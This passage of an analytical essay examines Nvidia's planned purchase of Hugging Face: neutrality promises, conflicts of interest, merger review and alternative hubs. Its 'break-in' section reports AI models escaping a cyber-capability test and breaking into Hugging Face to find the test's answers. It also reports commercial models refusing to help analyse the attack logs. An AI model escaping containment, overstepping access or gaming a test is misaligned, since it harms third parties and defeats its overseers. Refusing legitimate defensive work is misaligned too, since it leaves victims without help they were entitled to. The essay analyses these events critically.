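Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site will remain open to models from every developer. He says users will be able to choose their own software, cloud company, inference provider and chips, and won't need Nvidia's hardware to build or run anything through Hugging Face. According to Artificial Studio's account, Nvidia also commits in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to keeping the platform open "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", which includes letting people upload and download the models they choose.

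That last commitment could mean two quite different things for safety. The first half of the sentence, read literally, would stop Hugging Face from removing any model that someone wanted to share, and the uploader of an uncensored model could cite it. But a moderator could cite the second half, because the company's existing practices include removing models at its own discretion. Nvidia probably had competition in mind and gave little thought to moderation.

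Huang's post contains nothing specific about search ranking, default versions, the content policy or appeals. He mentions safety once, in a list of things Nvidia's engineers could help improve. Nvidia could therefore keep all its promises and still change which safeguards people get. For example, if Nvidia changed the default in Hugging Face's bridge to Ollama to a compression format that suited its own chips, users could still choose another format, but most would probably keep the default. Because the format can affect refusals, the switch would also be a safety decision, even if nobody at Nvidia treated it as one.

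DW reports that Delangue told CNBC the goal was to run an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team". Neither he nor Huang has described a separate board, an outside trustee or anything else that could protect this independence from Nvidia's management. A statement in a securities filing carries more legal weight than a blog post, but mainly for investors. It gives an uploader no obvious way to sue if Nvidia changes course in 2029.

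The promises also depend heavily on the people who made them. Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would keep fighting for open-source AI whoever led Nvidia, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). Nvidia soon reinstated Huang, but until then outsiders could not tell whether its next leader would care about open models.

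### Nvidia as owner and uploader

Huang calls Nvidia the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. StorageReview reproduces a chart in which Nvidia ranks first among organisations, with over 800 repositories. These figures count uploads, but Alibaba's Qwen is far ahead among language models in downloads. As the new owner, Nvidia would therefore decide how to display and moderate the models of its most successful competitor.

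Nvidia's interests extend well beyond its own uploads. It has invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories that develop advanced models, Kress said on an earnings call reported by Fortune (2026). It has also discussed buying Reflection AI, which makes open models, or investing more in it, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Owning the hub would let Nvidia see which models and datasets were gaining users, as Axios points out in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia could use that knowledge to decide what to build or whom to fund.

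The risk is that outsiders won't know the motive behind safety decisions. Suppose Hugging Face removes a modified Qwen model because it helps with cyber-attacks but leaves up a similar version of Nvidia's Nemotron. Staff might have received a complaint about only one of them, as may have happened with the modified GLM-5.3 models in October. An observer today would put the difference down to inconsistency, but under Nvidia's ownership would have reason to suspect favouritism. Hugging Face's public log doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. GitHub faced the same suspicion in 2021 over the Microsoft Exchange code.

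It's harder to say whether Nvidia would want stricter or looser moderation. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people run models. But models with their refusals removed are a small part of the traffic, and a scandal over them would damage Nvidia's brand, which is much more valuable than Hugging Face's. Nvidia could also easily afford the testing and staff that Hugging Face has lacked.

Nvidia has more to lose than Hugging Face from government pressure because it needs American export licences and wants to sell in China. *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, an analysis by the privacy-technology non-profit OpenMined, says the US administration is reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*, in The Straits Times, records that President Trump has said he did a deal with Nvidia's board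 for Huang's return. If officials wanted the largest hub to hide or drop Chinese models, Nvidia, as its owner, might find it hard to refuse. Nobody has reported such a request, and Huang co-wrote an open letter in July that argued against undue limits on open weights.

### What merger review can do

Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators allow it. In October, Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI". Officials also asked how Nvidia might use Hugging Face to harm rivals or gain leverage, and who Hugging Face's competitors are, according to the Reuters story on NDTV. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect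 AI Rivals* (2026). The Straits Times still listed the review among Nvidia's legal troubles after Huang's reinstatement.

Other authorities may follow. Kirkwood writes in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025) that the EU, Britain, France, South Korea and China had also opened inquiries into Nvidia's business practices by December 2025. The Indian Express expects scrutiny of the purchase in Europe, where Hugging Face has a large presence (*Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*, 2026).

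American merger law forbids purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The Justice Department can let a deal proceed, negotiate conditions, or ask a court to block it. Nvidia doesn't run a public hub comparable to Hugging Face, so the purchase would barely change concentration among hubs. The concern is that Nvidia, which has great power in the chip market, would gain control of a hub that rivals such as AMD need.

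Conditions on the sale could address that by requiring Nvidia to treat rivals' models equally in search, support rivals' chips in Hugging Face's software, and keep data about downloads of rivals' models from its own model and chip teams. But the department has no authority to decide whether Hugging Face should host uncensored models, or to make repackagers test whether their copies still refuse harmful requests. None of its reported questions concerns safety. Even a successful lawsuit would leave Hugging Face's content policy, discretion and large share of downloads unchanged.

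Competition conditions could still affect safety decisions indirectly. If Nvidia had to rank all developers' models by the same criteria, it would want an exception for harmful ones. Without limits, it could easily use that exception as an excuse to demote a competitor's models. Whoever oversaw the condition would need a published rule, a reason for each demotion and a record of comparable cases to check how Nvidia used the exception. Uploaders and researchers have wanted these from Hugging Face for years, and a regulator concerned only with fair treatment of AMD could end up obtaining some of them.

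Nvidia's past deals are a reason for some caution about relying on conditions. When it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China approved the purchase with seven conditions and kept two of them confidential, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*. In 2025 Chinese regulators made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions. Nvidia said the finding related to its compliance with US export controls, which would mean China was faulting it for obeying US law. A hub with users in nearly every country could easily face the same conflict, and its users couldn't hold it to conditions that were kept confidential.

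Regulators have also stopped an Nvidia acquisition outright. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to many competing companies, but it abandoned the plan in 2022 after the US Federal Trade Commission sued and authorities elsewhere objected. Artificial Studio compares Hugging Face to Arm because both are useful to rivals only as long as the rivals trust them. Nvidia's executives respond that closed models are the greater concentration of power and that a well-funded open hub counteracts it. This is a reasonable argument for such a hub, but it doesn't explain why the largest chipmaker should own it.

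### The break-in

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and service credentials. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could carry out cyber-attacks, and had reduced their refusals and turned off the usual filters to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

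Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps, and verified that its published software was clean. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that software can be clean even if an intruder had the access needed to change it. If an intruder replaced a popular model on a hub with one that had weaker refusals or a hidden trigger, programs around the world would download it automatically, and malware scanners would be very unlikely to detect it.

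To find out what the intruder had done, the security team needed to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face identified the models in a later report as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and complained that their safeguards treated studying an attack the same as launching one.

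The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own computers. The team finished in hours a job that it said would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the evidence never left its systems. noze adds that the team used a compressed copy made by the American chipmaker Nvidia. Neither company could have refused this use. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that the team had to remove the model's refusals first, so the episode is evidence for the value of open weights more than for the value of models with their refusals removed.

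### Who pays for someone else's safeguards

OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face, and other people had tightened the safeguards on the models Hugging Face wanted to use for its defence. Hugging Face made neither decision, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and find another model during the emergency. The research firm Forrester sees a wider problem in how much organisations now rely on safety controls that others operate.

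OpenMined argues that the models could do the work, but the providers had no way to check who was asking. A request full of attack code looks much the same whether it comes from a victim or an attacker, so the providers' filters weren't necessarily badly designed. Providers also have a reason to refuse too often, because they get the blame if they help an attacker, while the harm from refusing a victim falls mostly on the victim.

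This can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of such requests come from attackers, that helping an attacker does 100 units of harm, and that refusing a defender does 10. Answering causes an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of harm per request, while refusing causes 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so it is better to answer. But if the provider bears half of the harm from helping attackers and a twentieth of the harm from refusing defenders, it bears an average of 1 unit by answering and only 0.49 by refusing, so it will refuse.

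With these numbers, answering is better for everyone combined if attackers send less than about 9% of the requests, and better for the provider if they send less than about 1%. Verifying customers in advance can bring the share of attackers among them below even the provider's limit. OpenAI has such a programme, which gives approved defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities, but it added Hugging Face only after the break-in. Joining one company's programme also wouldn't have changed another company's filters.

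OpenMined proposes a technical solution in which the request carries proof that the evidence came from Hugging Face's own servers. This could be useful, but OpenMined is promoting its own framework and hasn't shown that it would work in an emergency. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives simpler advice: security teams should test commercial models on real attack material before they need them, and keep an open-weight model ready.

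That advice suits an organisation with Hugging Face's computers and expertise. In the comments on the company's disclosure, one reader asked whether smaller victims without such hardware would be "flapping in the breeze", and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four small machines. Even if it does, a small organisation such as a dental practice won't maintain them. Most victims will depend for help on the rules of hosted services or on a security company that has prepared for them.

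Hugging Face also had a commercial interest in the lesson it drew, since it distributes open models, but it wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The break-in shows that a single strict rule, applied without knowing who is asking, can seriously harm the people it is meant to protect. It doesn't show that open weights favour defenders overall, because criminals can also get the same kind of model that helped Hugging Face's team, and the modified versions of its successor, GLM-5.3.

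### Alternatives to a single hub

Delangue answers people who distrust the sale by saying, "Everyone can fork our open source if they're not happy about it." Forking software means copying it and developing the copy independently. SiliconANGLE, which reports the remark, considers the threat of forking a stronger check on Nvidia than any promise, because Nvidia is paying for trust that it would lose if it ran the platform to favor itself.

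The threat is real but weaker than this suggests. A copy of Hugging Face's software doesn't include its 3 million models, its 18 million users or the links that lead to its pages. Many programs also fetch models through a Hugging Face library that uses the company's address by default, as noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out. Users can change the address with one setting, but they have to know the setting exists and have another source of models.

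Storage is a relatively small obstacle, because about 44,000 models account for nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads. If each were 40 gigabytes, roughly the size of gpt-oss-20b at 16 bits, they would fill about 1.8 petabytes, less than Hugging Face now provides to the non-profit Ai2. Delivering the files to millions of people would cost far more than storing them.

Alternatives to Hugging Face already exist or could appear soon, and they weaken enforcement to different degrees. A mirror is a site that automatically copies another site's contents. ModelScope, Alibaba's hub, has its own catalogue and rules. Rival chipmakers and cloud companies might fund a new hub if they no longer trust Hugging Face, and Artificial Studio says several analysts expect this. Individuals can also keep the files they care about.

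| Alternative | Protection if Hugging Face fails or changes its rules | What happens to a model that Hugging Face removes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror that copies deletions | Good for outages, poor for unwanted removals | It disappears at the next update |
| Mirror that never deletes | Good for both | It stays available, even if it is illegal |
| ModelScope | Good for the models it carries | It stays until ModelScope removes its own copy |
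| New hub backed by rivals | Good once developers publish there too | The new hub decides |
| Personal archive | Good for one person or organisation | It stays with its owner, who may upload it again |

Hugging Face's deletions also take effect on any mirror that copies them all. A mirror that copies none keeps offering even the models whose removal nearly everyone supports, such as one made to produce child abuse images. Personal archives are the hardest to affect, but their owners also miss corrections.

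ModelScope would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but it has a similar conflict of interest because its owner makes Qwen. It must also follow Chinese rules on political content, so a user who moves there to escape one government's influence would come under another's. Using both hubs makes more sense than replacing one with the other, since each is likely to carry some models that the other is under pressure to remove.

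Independent copies also help detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the hash of a model on Hugging Face differs from that of the supposedly identical file on ModelScope or the developer's own site, somebody has altered one of them. A user who relies only on Hugging Face has no independent hash to compare, because an intruder who can replace the model might also replace the hash on its page.

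The sale may spread distribution across more sites. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the coding company Cursor after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's parent, and AMD or Google might become reluctant to depend on a hub owned by Nvidia. If they moved their models elsewhere, Nvidia would have less power over the market, but Hugging Face's moderators would also have less control over harmful models, and several smaller teams would each have to find the same files.

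Hubs could limit that loss by sharing the reason for each removal along with the lists of files. A mirror might automatically delete a model that Hugging Face had removed as child abuse material, but have its own staff review one removed for breaking a licence or embarrassing a politician. Hugging Face would have to record a specific reason each time, which EU law already requires it to give the uploader.
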